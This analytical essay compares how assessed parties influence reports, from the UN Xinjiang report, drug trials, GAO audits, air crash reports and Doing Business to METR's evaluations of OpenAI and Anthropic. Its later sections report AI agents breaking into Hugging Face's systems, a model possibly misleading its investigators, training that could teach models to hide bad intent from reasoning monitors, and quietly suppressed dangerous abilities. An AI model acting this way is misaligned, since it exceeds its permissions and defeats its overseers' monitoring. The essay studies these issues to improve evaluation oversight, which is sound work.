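Michelle Bachelet published the Xinjiang report at 11:47 pm on August 31, with 13 minutes of her term left. According to Manila Bulletin's *Bombshell UN Xinjiang report lists litany of rights abuses; Beijing 'firmly opposed'* (2022), OHCHR judged the allegations of torture credible and concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and others might amount to crimes against humanity.

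OHCHR attached China's reply to its report at the Chinese government's request. In the reply, China said the report was based on "disinformation and lies" and called for a UN investigation into crimes by the United States and other Western countries (reported in the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*).

Whether China saw the draft is still disputed. OHCHR states in the report that it shared the assessment for factual comments, as it normally does. On the day of publication, China's ambassador to the UN in New York, Zhang Jun, said that China had not seen it. His statement is hard to reconcile with the input Bachelet described a week earlier, unless he meant the final version.

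The cause of the delay is also unclear. Bachelet's office repeatedly gave China's comments as one reason. But when she returned from China, she spoke of sharing the updated assessment as a future step. Unless her office had already shown China an earlier version, the comment period can explain at most about the last three months of the delay, not the eight months between her September announcement and the visit. Swissinfo reports theories among rights groups that Bachelet was giving in to Chinese pressure or that she was negotiating for access to Xinjiang. Hot Air's *China came close to burying UN report documenting the ongoing crimes* (2022), an opinion piece, relays a *Financial Times* story that she had opposed publication because she didn't want to alienate China. She said she had resisted pressure from both sides.

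We know even less about whether OHCHR softened the text. Domino Theory, citing Politico, repeats one unnamed diplomat's claim that OHCHR watered down the section on forced sterilization in the final hours so that nobody could use it to allege genocide. The published report has about four pages on reproductive rights and never mentions genocide. This fits the diplomat's claim, but OHCHR may never have planned to use the word. Nobody has published a draft that could settle the matter.

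A year later, an OHCHR spokesperson said the office still stood by the assessment's call for accountability, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

### What a reply achieves, and what an open deadline risks

In both cases, the published reply gave the government a place for objections that OHCHR had not accepted, so OHCHR didn't have to choose between ignoring them and weakening its findings. The Xinjiang report contains both the finding on crimes against humanity and China's flat denial. A reply also commits the government to a written position, which others can later test against new evidence.

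The chance to reply did not persuade either government to accept the report about it. China wanted its reply annexed and the whole report suppressed. Rwanda wanted the text changed and backed its demand with a threat over peacekeeping. Similarly, a developer with a right of reply might still push for edits, or refuse evaluators access next time, if it cares more about the finding than about the chance to answer it.

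A reply can contain material that should not be published. China's reply arrived at the last minute and included names and pictures of individuals, which OHCHR had to black out for privacy. This delayed the report on its final day (The Guardian's *China’s treatment of Uyghurs may be crime against humanity* (2022)). An AI developer could do similar damage if its reply included an evaluator's secret test questions, because future models might then be trained on them. The evaluator would need some power to remove such material from a reply, and time to do it.

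The two cases differ most in how the delay ended. Pillay extended the comment period on the Congo report by one month, announced the new date and kept to it. Bachelet's office missed its own forecasts and didn't set a new date until June 2022. During that time, the Chinese government had good reason to keep asking for more discussion. Renee Xia, who directs a network of Chinese human rights groups, warned that a whitewash became more likely the longer the report stayed unpublished.

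Two cases are too few to show that the deadline made the difference. China has far more influence at the UN than Rwanda, and the leak of the Congo draft would have made a long delay awkward. The NZ Herald reported that Bachelet's promise in June set off many private campaigns by governments and others, both for and against publication. The deadline didn't prevent this lobbying, but it limited how long it could last. The date she chose was when her job ended, and was unrelated to the report or to any rule on comments. If she had stayed for a second term, the report might have waited longer.

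The long silence also damaged trust in the report. Diplomats and UN officials said it had been nearly ready for months, according to The New York Sun, so outsiders had to guess whether OHCHR was checking facts, bargaining for a visit or giving in to pressure. Even if every late change was an honest correction, OHCHR can't easily prove it now. It could have avoided much of the suspicion by announcing when it sent China the draft and when comments were due, and then publishing a list of the changes it made in response.

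## What do clinical trials, government audits and air accident reports add?

The IMF, FATF and the UN assess governments, whereas an AI developer is a private company that can lose money because of what an evaluator publishes. Drug companies are in much the same position when they pay academics to test their products, and researchers have compared what those companies could do to a paper with what its readers were told. Government auditors and air accident investigators follow written rules that let the assessed party comment on a draft while the author keeps control of it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings show how a result can change even when the assessed party has no formal right to edit it.

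### Drug companies and the papers they pay for

Before a clinical trial starts, an ethics committee approves its protocol, the detailed plan of the study. The protocol, which journal readers rarely see, often specifies what the company paying for the trial may do with the academics' draft paper.

*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006), first published in English in the medical journal *JAMA*, compared the protocols of 44 Danish trials with the published papers. The researchers chose Denmark after failing to get access to British protocols, according to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009). A national drug industry body later accused them of scientific misconduct, but a separate team found a similar pattern in 647 protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues,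 2016, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*). *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) examined a more recent sample of Danish protocols, obtained through freedom of information requests.

| Study | Trials | What the company could do | What others were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44, approved in 1994–95 | Owned the data or had to approve the paper in 22; had other holds over publication in 18 more | No paper mentioned the ownership or the approval right |
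| Kasenda and colleagues | 647, approved in 2000–03 | Could reject, or at least review, any paper in 393 | Of 240 papers from these trials, 45 disclosed the right, 177 didn't mention it, and 18 suggested that there were no constraints |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42, approved in 2012–13 | Restricted publication in 30, including 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored | No consent form told patients about the restrictions |

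These figures combine rights of very different strength. Kasenda and colleagues meant to count vetoes separately from rights to comment, but merged the two because the protocols were too ambiguous. Paludan-Müller and colleagues could usually tell them apart. In 13 of the trials they studied, the academics had to comply with the company's comments, which is close to OpenAI's approval clause. In 14, the academics could ignore the comments. The company could delay publication in 21.

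The studies are strong evidence that company control is common and that readers seldom learn of it. The 18 misleading papers are the most troubling, because even a careful reader who looked for a statement about the company's role would have been misled. Since September 2008, US law has required the disclosure of agreements that restrict a trial's lead investigator from discussing the results, according to Williams, Tse and Zarin (2009). The public register ClinicalTrials.gov, which has no equivalent for AI evaluations, sorts these agreements partly by the length of the delay, with one category for up to 60 days and another for up to 180.

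It is much harder to say how this control affects the results. Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask the academics whether companies had used their rights, and say they can't estimate the effect on the content or timing of papers. Their figures do allow a crude comparison. By April 2013, journals had published 61% of the trials in which the company could review or reject papers, and 72% of those in which it had agreed to no constraints. This gap is consistent with companies blocking papers, but it could easily be chance, because the unconstrained group had only 39 trials. Academics rather than companies had also run most of those trials.

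*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) surveyed lead academic authors from 200 industry-funded trials in leading medical journals, and 80 answered. Three said the company had delayed publication. Nine reported disagreements with the company, mostly minor ones about trial design or reporting. One described the company's response to a disagreement as "Want to postpone and change the wording".

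These numbers are reassuringly low, but the survey could only reach academics whose papers had been published, so it missed any whose company had blocked the paper. Most respondents were also still working with the company or expected to do so again, which gave them some reason to avoid criticizing it, even in a confidential survey.

Rasmussen and colleagues also noticed that companies could influence publication through co-authorship, even without a contractual right to approve the paper. Eight academics volunteered that their contract let the company review the paper but not approve it. In six of those eight trials, company employees were co-authors, and a paper normally needs the agreement of all its authors. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, had found that companies had some influence over publication in 64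 of 69 trials. In 56 of those 64, the influence came through co-authorship, which someone reading only the contracts would have missed.

Some restrictions have a good reason. Many trials run at dozens of hospitals, and if each hospital published its own patients' results first, a small early sample could badly mislead readers. A company may also need time to file a patent. Kasenda and colleagues accept both as reasons for a limited delay only, and they don't consider a general appeal to confidentiality sufficient.

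Trial sponsors also have more control over the research than AI developers usually have over evaluations. In Rasmussen and colleagues' sample, company staff took part in the data analysis in 73% of trials and academics in 40%. An evaluator that runs its own tests and keeps its own records is harder for a developer to influence, whatever its contract says about the final text.

### Auditors who must explain what they changed

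The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Agency Protocols* give an agency two chances to comment, each for a different purpose.

After collecting and analysing their data, GAO staff meet the agency to check that the main facts are current, correct and complete. They may provide a written statement of the facts, and they may discuss their likely conclusions, but not in writing. For example, if GAO found that an agency inspected 300 of its 1,000 dams last year, the agency could produce records of another 40 inspections at this meeting, before seeing a draft that calls the number inadequate. The two sides should then at least agree on the number before they argue about whether it is adequate.

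The agency then receives the full draft and usually has 7 to 30 days to comment. A few bodies, including the Federal Reserve, get 30 days by law for certain audits. An agency that wants more than 30 days must show the head of GAO that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. The U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports* bars GAO from delaying a report because an agency has failed to comment. GAO publishes the report without the comments and says why they are missing.

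GAO asks the audited agency for a single position on the main findings, with reasons for any disagreement. It prints the agency's letter in the report and responds to it there. An official who thinks a finding is unfair therefore has to say so in public, alongside the auditors' reply. This probably discourages weak objections, though it may also encourage agencies to write their letters with the press in mind.

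GAO does not print the technical comments that agencies submit separately, so an agency could use them to press for a softer conclusion without readers knowing. The law partly addresses this by requiring the final report to describe and explain any significant change GAO makes to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments.

GAO decides which changes are significant, but others may check its decisions. A member of Congress who requested the audit can also request the draft while the audited agency is reviewing it. Anyone who has both the draft and the final report can see which changes GAO left out of its explanation. The IMF's Executive Board can make a similar comparison.

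The agency has much more power over what is kept secret. GAO asks it to mark anything classified or sensitive in the draft and has to respect the markings, so an agency could misuse them to hide an embarrassing passage. GAO does set a deadline for this security review, normally the same one as for comments, so the review isn't supposed to delay the report indefinitely.

GAO also takes precautions against leaks. If a draft is especially sensitive, GAO may have agency officials read it in front of GAO staff and return every copy at the end. But officials who can only take notes in a meeting room will find fewer mistakes than those who can check each number against the agency's records.

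These rules are mainly relevant to accuracy and publication lag. They show that an auditor can give the assessed party a proper chance to respond without giving it a veto or an open-ended delay. They are weaker evidence about candor, because they don't show how often GAO softens a draft or how many errors the comments catch. GAO also has a legal right to audit federal agencies, so an agency that dislikes one report can't refuse the next audit. An AI evaluator with the same rules but no such right would have more reason to be cautious in its reports.

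### Crash investigators and their dissenters

Airlines and aircraft makers can lose a lot of money over an accident report. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international standards for these reports. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. Other countries can take part, including those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country.

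The lead investigators send every participating country a confidential draft of the final report and ask for significant comments backed by evidence. The airline and the manufacturer can see the draft too, but they comment through their own governments. If a country replies within 60 days, the investigators either amend the report to include the substance of its comments or, if the country wishes, attach the comments to the report. If no country replies in time, the investigators can publish, unless they have agreed to an extension.

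The investigators can therefore reject a comment, but they can't keep it from being published. Annex 13 also limits the comments a country can attach to specific technical points on which the two sides could not agree, and excludes editorial matters. China's reply to the Xinjiang report called for an investigation of the United States, so it would not have qualified.

The procedure still depends on the lead investigators following it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, American investigators thought the Ethiopian draft included too little about how the crew had performed, and asked for their comments to go into the final report. When the report came out in December 2022, they complained that it contained only a link to an earlier version of the comments, and published their full comments on their own website.

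If an evaluator left out a large AI developer's reply, the developer could publish it within the hour. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can't publish findings that the developer removes. Treating replies fairly matters, but the developer needs less protection than the evaluator.

Sixty days for comments is tolerable in air accident investigations because they are slow. Under Annex 13, countries should publish within 12 months if they can, and many take longer. A two-month wait would do far more harm to an AI evaluation. Like GAO's protocols, Annex 13 shows that investigators can take comments from companies with a lot at stake and still write the report themselves, but it doesn't show how much a typical draft changes or whether investigators hold back criticism before they send it.

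### How *Doing Business* changed after it was finished

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries by how easy it was to run a business there. Governments cared about their rankings and often complained. The Bank hired outside lawyers, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), who examined how several countries' results came to change. For their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, they interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and reviewed 80,000 documents.

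In 2017 the Bank was trying to raise more capital from its member countries, including China. Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The team behind the report calculated that China would fall to 85th in the next edition. On October 16, one of the team's leaders approved the final text for printing.

The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate where China would rank if its score included Hong Kong, and the answer was 70th. According to the investigators, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for a different solution. Bank staff also asked China's representative on the Board how the country would react to a fall, and learned that it would be displeased. The team's leaders then looked for data they could change with some justification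 and altered three items, and China finished 78th again.

One of the three concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. The team had given China only part of the available credit for it, then gave more. Experts disagreed about what the law did, so the new score was defensible. If China had asked for the same change in a formal accuracy check, a fair-minded reviewer might well have approved it. But the team had reopened the question because of who would benefit, and had not looked for equally debatable points in other countries' favour. Someone judging each correction on its merits could miss this selective treatment.

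Georgieva, who had become head of the IMF by the time the investigators reported, said she disagreed with these findings, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). The IMF's Executive Board reviewed the matter and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered illegitimate changes, and they took care not to accuse any Chinese official of acting improperly. Governments were entitled to complain, and the people who changed the numbers in response worked for the Bank.

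There is less doubt that staff felt pressure. In *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), the World Bank's internal auditors report that nine of the 15 team members interviewed said they had come under direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done it. Many feared retaliation, and the outside investigators heard that people on short contracts feared it most. Staff did not report the problem to the Bank's management until June 2020, more than two and a half years after the China changes.

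Money may also have played a part. The Bank sold advice to governments, some of it on how to improve their *Doing Business* results, and Saudi Arabia was an important customer. The investigators concluded that a senior official had probably got the team to raise Saudi Arabia's score in the 2020 edition, partly to reward the country. The pressure didn't always favour the country, though. The investigators found that the same official had ordered the team to leave out some of Azerbaijan's reforms because he didn't believe they were real.

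This is strong evidence that influence can make a published result less candid without any formal right of review. No government had to invoke a right to edit, and removing such a right from an AI developer's contract would leave similar channels open. The developer's executives could still telephone an evaluator's director, who might be worried about access to the next model. But we can't tell from one organisation's failure how common this is, or whether a formal right would have made it worse.

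The internal auditors' figures suggest that requiring a documented reason for each change would partly help. Over three editions, the team made 112 changes after circulating the draft within the Bank. Nine lacked a properly documented reason, and those were the same nine that staff later reported as irregular. Five of the nine had passed the team's normal three-stage review, so a missing explanation was a better warning sign than a missed review. However, the auditors knew which changes were suspect when they judged the paperwork, which may have made the match look closer than it was.

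The outside investigators suggested a stricter approach, in which nobody beyond the team would see the rankings until they were final. That would have made it harder for the president's aides to intervene in 2017. But the team would also have lost some useful comments, because the other 103 late changes had documented reasons, and some of those changes came from colleagues who had read the draft.

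## What happened to AI evaluations that developers saw first?

Most public evidence about how developers change outside evaluations comes from METR, which has described how OpenAI and Anthropic handled several of its reports since August 2025. At first the companies removed little, and METR said its conclusions had not changed. Two later cases were more serious. In August 2026 METR changed the emphasis and tone of a report after OpenAI commented on it, and in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR also published criticisms that neither company is likely to have welcomed.

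The table gives METR's account of the five best-documented cases.

| Report | Developer's right | What changed in METR's text | METR's statement about the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Approve the text | Removed checklist details, long extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report | No effect on conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Nothing | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
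| Review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact, or veto the whole review | Reworded one minor criticism | Not important to any major conclusion |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Paraphrased many quotations, removed some figures and methods, and edited emphasis and tone | No important redactions except those noted in the text |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence | Highest-level conclusions shared freely, and every important redaction described |

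### GPT-5

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. In an online comment, Lucas Sato of METR said it had redacted details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

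An evaluator can't see how a developer trained its model, so METR uses the checklist to ask the developer to confirm certain assumptions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar checklist. In one item, the developer is asked to confirm that it did not train the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, since that could make the model's test results misleadingly poor. If a developer confirms such an item with reservations, the exact wording of its answer could matter a good deal to another expert.

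Sato's statement is about what METR concluded. A redaction statement can't rule out that someone else would have become more worried after reading the same answers. This is probably a small problem for GPT-5, because METR could still publish detailed results from its own tests.

OpenAI's review doesn't seem to have caused much delay. Only six days passed between the interim report and publication, and METR could hardly have published an evaluation of GPT-5 before OpenAI announced the model.

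### When Anthropic revised its own reports

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, a criticism can disappear either because Anthropic edited the review or because Anthropic fixed the problem in the report.

Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help bring about a later catastrophe. METR received a draft on August 20, 2025, both with and without Anthropic's planned redactions. It also read an internal Anthropic review, got answers to its checklist, and interviewed one employee to check those answers.

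METR's review contained 9 minor and 3 significant criticisms when it was published on October 28, down from 17 minor and 6 significant ones in an earlier version. The number fell because Anthropic revised its own report to address many of the criticisms, although METR also added some new ones. According to METR, Anthropic reviewed the text of METR's review under a non-disclosure agreement but made no changes to it.

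One exchange with METR made Anthropic's report more accurate and less favourable to the company. Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing about them, the model may learn to stop writing about them without changing what it does. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of training of this kind. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

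This is good evidence for letting evaluators and developers talk before publication. It is weaker evidence for giving developers a right to review drafts, because Anthropic learned of the mistake from METR's questions and could answer them without seeing METR's draft.

Readers of the October review couldn't see the criticisms that METR had dropped. METR's two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, which cover Anthropic's versions of February 11 and March 3, 2026, made this possible. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists what METR took out between the two. Putting the appendices together shows who made each change:

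| Change | Who made it, and why | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Two significant and six minor criticisms dropped | METR, after Anthropic revised its report | The full text of each dropped criticism |
| Several criticisms dropped or downgraded after private answers | METR, after Anthropic gave it more information | That this happened, and sometimes the gist of the answer |
| One minor criticism reworded | METR, during Anthropic's review of the text | The final wording and the subject of the change |
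| Five passages cut from the public risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic's stated reason for each cut, and METR's opinion of it |

One of the significant criticisms METR dropped was about where dangerous goals might come from. Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and METR objected that a model might also pick up such goals in other stages. Readers can compare the objection with Anthropic's revised text and judge whether the company answered it.

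Readers can't fully check METR's decisions to drop or downgrade criticisms because of private answers. In one case, METR had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. METR downgraded the concern to a minor one after Anthropic gave it more detail about how the tasks had been scanned. It did report that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human check had found nothing worse in those. The downgrade sounds reasonable, but readers have to rely on METR for most of the reasons behind it.

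Anthropic had very little direct effect on METR's text. METR reworded one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR also assessed the five cuts Anthropic made to Anthropic's own report. It thought publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.

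Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it let METR publish some pointed criticism. For example, Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR explained that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

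In May 2026 METR was harsher about a section of another Anthropic report, which covered whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. METR again published an original and an updated review. It wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on non-public material, such as Anthropic's internal review and some results of its monitoring.

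These reviews show that a developer with strong review rights may still allow serious criticism, but METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time. Nobody outside the two organisations knows what Anthropic would have done if METR had concluded that a model on sale was too dangerous. METR wanted Anthropic to have weaker rights, and wrote in March that it aimed to limit them to redactions in future reviews.

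The March review took a month, including at most eight days for Anthropic's final check. METR sent Anthropic its updated text on March 4 and published the review on its website on March 12. By then the public had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks. METR counted the lack of major incidents during those weeks as evidence that the model was safe, which made it more confident in its conclusion. But the review came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

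METR advises readers to start with its review of the original February version, which better shows what Anthropic had considered good enough before an outsider objected. The updated review better reflects the text the public would get.

### How independent was the OpenAI investigation?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study how the agents had behaved. The three published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

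The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data. They also used about $400,000 worth of free model time.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but the answer could shift some of the blame away from the company. The agreement excluded the full extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards,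 its own investigation and its planned repairs.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, which both sides had agreed the investigators could describe. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of method. In one footnote, the investigators estimate that resets erased 7.5% of one kind of activity from the records. They write that they think the true figure is lower, but that OpenAI redacted their reasons.

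In their redaction statement, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is more useful than a general assurance, because readers can find the important gaps in the text. But the statement covers only redactions. The investigators also made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to other feedback from OpenAI. Those edits could have made the report gentler without making the statement false, and readers can't check because the earlier drafts are private.

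The investigators did publish a detailed timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 29–31 | First visit. OpenAI provides about 280 transcripts. |
| August 1 | The investigators submit a first report and warn that they can't draw confident conclusions. |
| August 2 | OpenAI comments, and the investigators send a heavily revised draft that evening. |
| August 5–6 | Second visit |
| August 7 | The investigators submit an expanded draft and warn that their transcripts cover only a minority of the relevant activity. |
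| August 12 | OpenAI returns comments and redactions, confirms that the transcripts cover about 30% of the activity, and offers a fuller set. |
| August 15–16 | Third visit. OpenAI provides about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. |
| August 19 | The investigators submit another expanded draft. |
| August 20 | OpenAI returns comments and redactions. |
| August 21 | The investigators submit a revised draft. |
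| August 24 | OpenAI returns its last redactions and edits. |
| August 26 | The investigators and OpenAI publish separate reports. |

Publication came 25 days after the first report and a week after the August 19 draft. OpenAI took about ten days in all to comment on the drafts of August 1, 7, 19 and 21. The investigators spent much of the remaining time on new evidence.

That evidence greatly improved the report. After the third visit, the investigators had a little over 90% of the relevant activity instead of about 30%. They had told OpenAI they were willing to publish with the smaller set if they could describe its limits. OpenAI could therefore either hand over more data or let the public read that the investigators had seen a minority of the transcripts. Seeing the draft may well have led OpenAI to share more data, although it might have done so anyway.

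Even so, critics have a strong case for not calling this investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected the first transcripts, and could remove anything that wasn't public. It also supplied the main tool for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident. The investigators relied heavily on it because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They warned that it had made errors and that they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

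The most damaging evidence is a footnote in which the investigators wrote that they had been aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. This is close to admitting that they softened the report in advance, and it resembles what many IMF mission chiefs said about needing good relations with governments.

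The investigators stand by their substantive claims. They disclosed the limits on their work and praised OpenAI for bringing them in early, sharing unredacted transcripts and inviting them back. If they had started after OpenAI finished its own investigation, they might have had more complete data, but OpenAI would have had longer to settle on its version of events.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "independent". The evidence suggests that the investigators reached their own conclusions, but they did not choose their questions independently, and the footnote gives some reason to doubt that they stated everything as bluntly as they would have in private.

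The public still learned more than it would have from OpenAI alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt it had given the agents and all the messages they had exchanged. The outside report, even after redaction, ran to 91 pages and quoted the agents directly. But OpenAI's report covered matters the investigators had agreed not to examine, including its monitoring's failure to alert staff. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and so couldn't correct it.

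### Anthropic's research speed: conclusions without most of the evidence

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

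Meanwhile, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't share everything publicly because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic no longer had a veto over METR's risk analysis. That was an improvement on the March terms.

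In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR disclosed that Anthropic had used its right to redact "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other AI developers. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

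METR could still publish its main conclusion. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. METR was quite unsure about this. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and that one of its calculations gave 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

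This uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. If the evidence had been clear, readers would have lost little by taking METR's word for it. But another expert might have estimated 1.4 or 2.8 from the same interviews and data, and the public has no way to find out.

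Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member who had also worked on the OpenAI investigation, had made a similar argument in a personal capacity a few weeks earlier. She wrote that the world can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that the science of how humans might lose control of AI was still too young for evaluators to simply check a company's claims against settled methods.

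Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be genuine. A full account of how a leading developer doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which many people who worry about AI safety would consider dangerous. But readers can't judge from the published text whether Anthropic redacted the right material.

The redactions didn't remove all the bad news. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covered the company's August 2026 report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That second conclusion is a better test of candor than the estimate of research speed. Anthropic's chief executive had already warned in September that AI progress was too fast, so a high estimate supported his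 position, while the conclusion about the threshold suggested that the company might have misjudged its own models.

METR also showed that Anthropic had been more certain in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", without indicating how close it was. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2, and the company added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from Anthropic's private numbers that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

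METR published both documents a week after it finished its work at Anthropic, so the comment period can't have caused much delay. But the finding about the threshold concerned the models of July 15 and appeared 16 weeks later, which is a long time in AI for an early warning.

It is too early to compare METR's inquiry into incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models with the one at OpenAI. Anthropic promised in general terms in October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but as of December 5, 2026, METR's home page featured no report about the Claude incidents.

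### Limits on scope, and evaluations with no company involved

A developer that controls what an evaluator can examine has less need to edit the evaluator's report. OpenAI's investigators couldn't publish an embarrassing conclusion about its safeguards because they had agreed not to study them. Their statement about redactions could not reveal this kind of gap, so readers know about it only because the investigators also published the terms of their work.

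A developer limits an evaluation most completely by refusing to provide the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Counting redactions would miss this kind of influence, because there was no draft for Anthropic to edit.

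Limits on scope can be reasonable. Three people with six days couldn't have examined both all of OpenAI's security and the behaviour of more than a thousand agents, and a narrow question often gets a better answer. But a company can more easily choose narrow questions that favour it, and nobody else may be able to investigate the ones it leaves out.

METR has also evaluated some models without dealing with their developers. It keeps a list of 15 evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three, published between February and June 2025, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so METR didn't need permission to test them and no company could redact its findings.

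METR had complete control over these texts, but it got no private answers from DeepSeek about how the models were trained, and it couldn't start evaluating them before their release. It published its evaluation of V3 about seven weeks after the model's release in late December 2024, and its evaluation of R1 about six weeks after that model's release on January 20, 2025. METR's GPT-5 evaluation, which OpenAI had to approve, came out on the day of the launch. Early access can therefore save far more time than prior review takes, at least when the developer wants the report to appear.

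We can conclude little about candor from this comparison, because the DeepSeek and Qwen evaluations covered different models and questions from METR's work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. A difference in tone could easily have other causes. In a fairer test, one team would evaluate a released model with public access only, while another team from the same organisation evaluated it in partnership with the developer, though the two teams would still be looking at different evidence.

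### Who can check METR's account?

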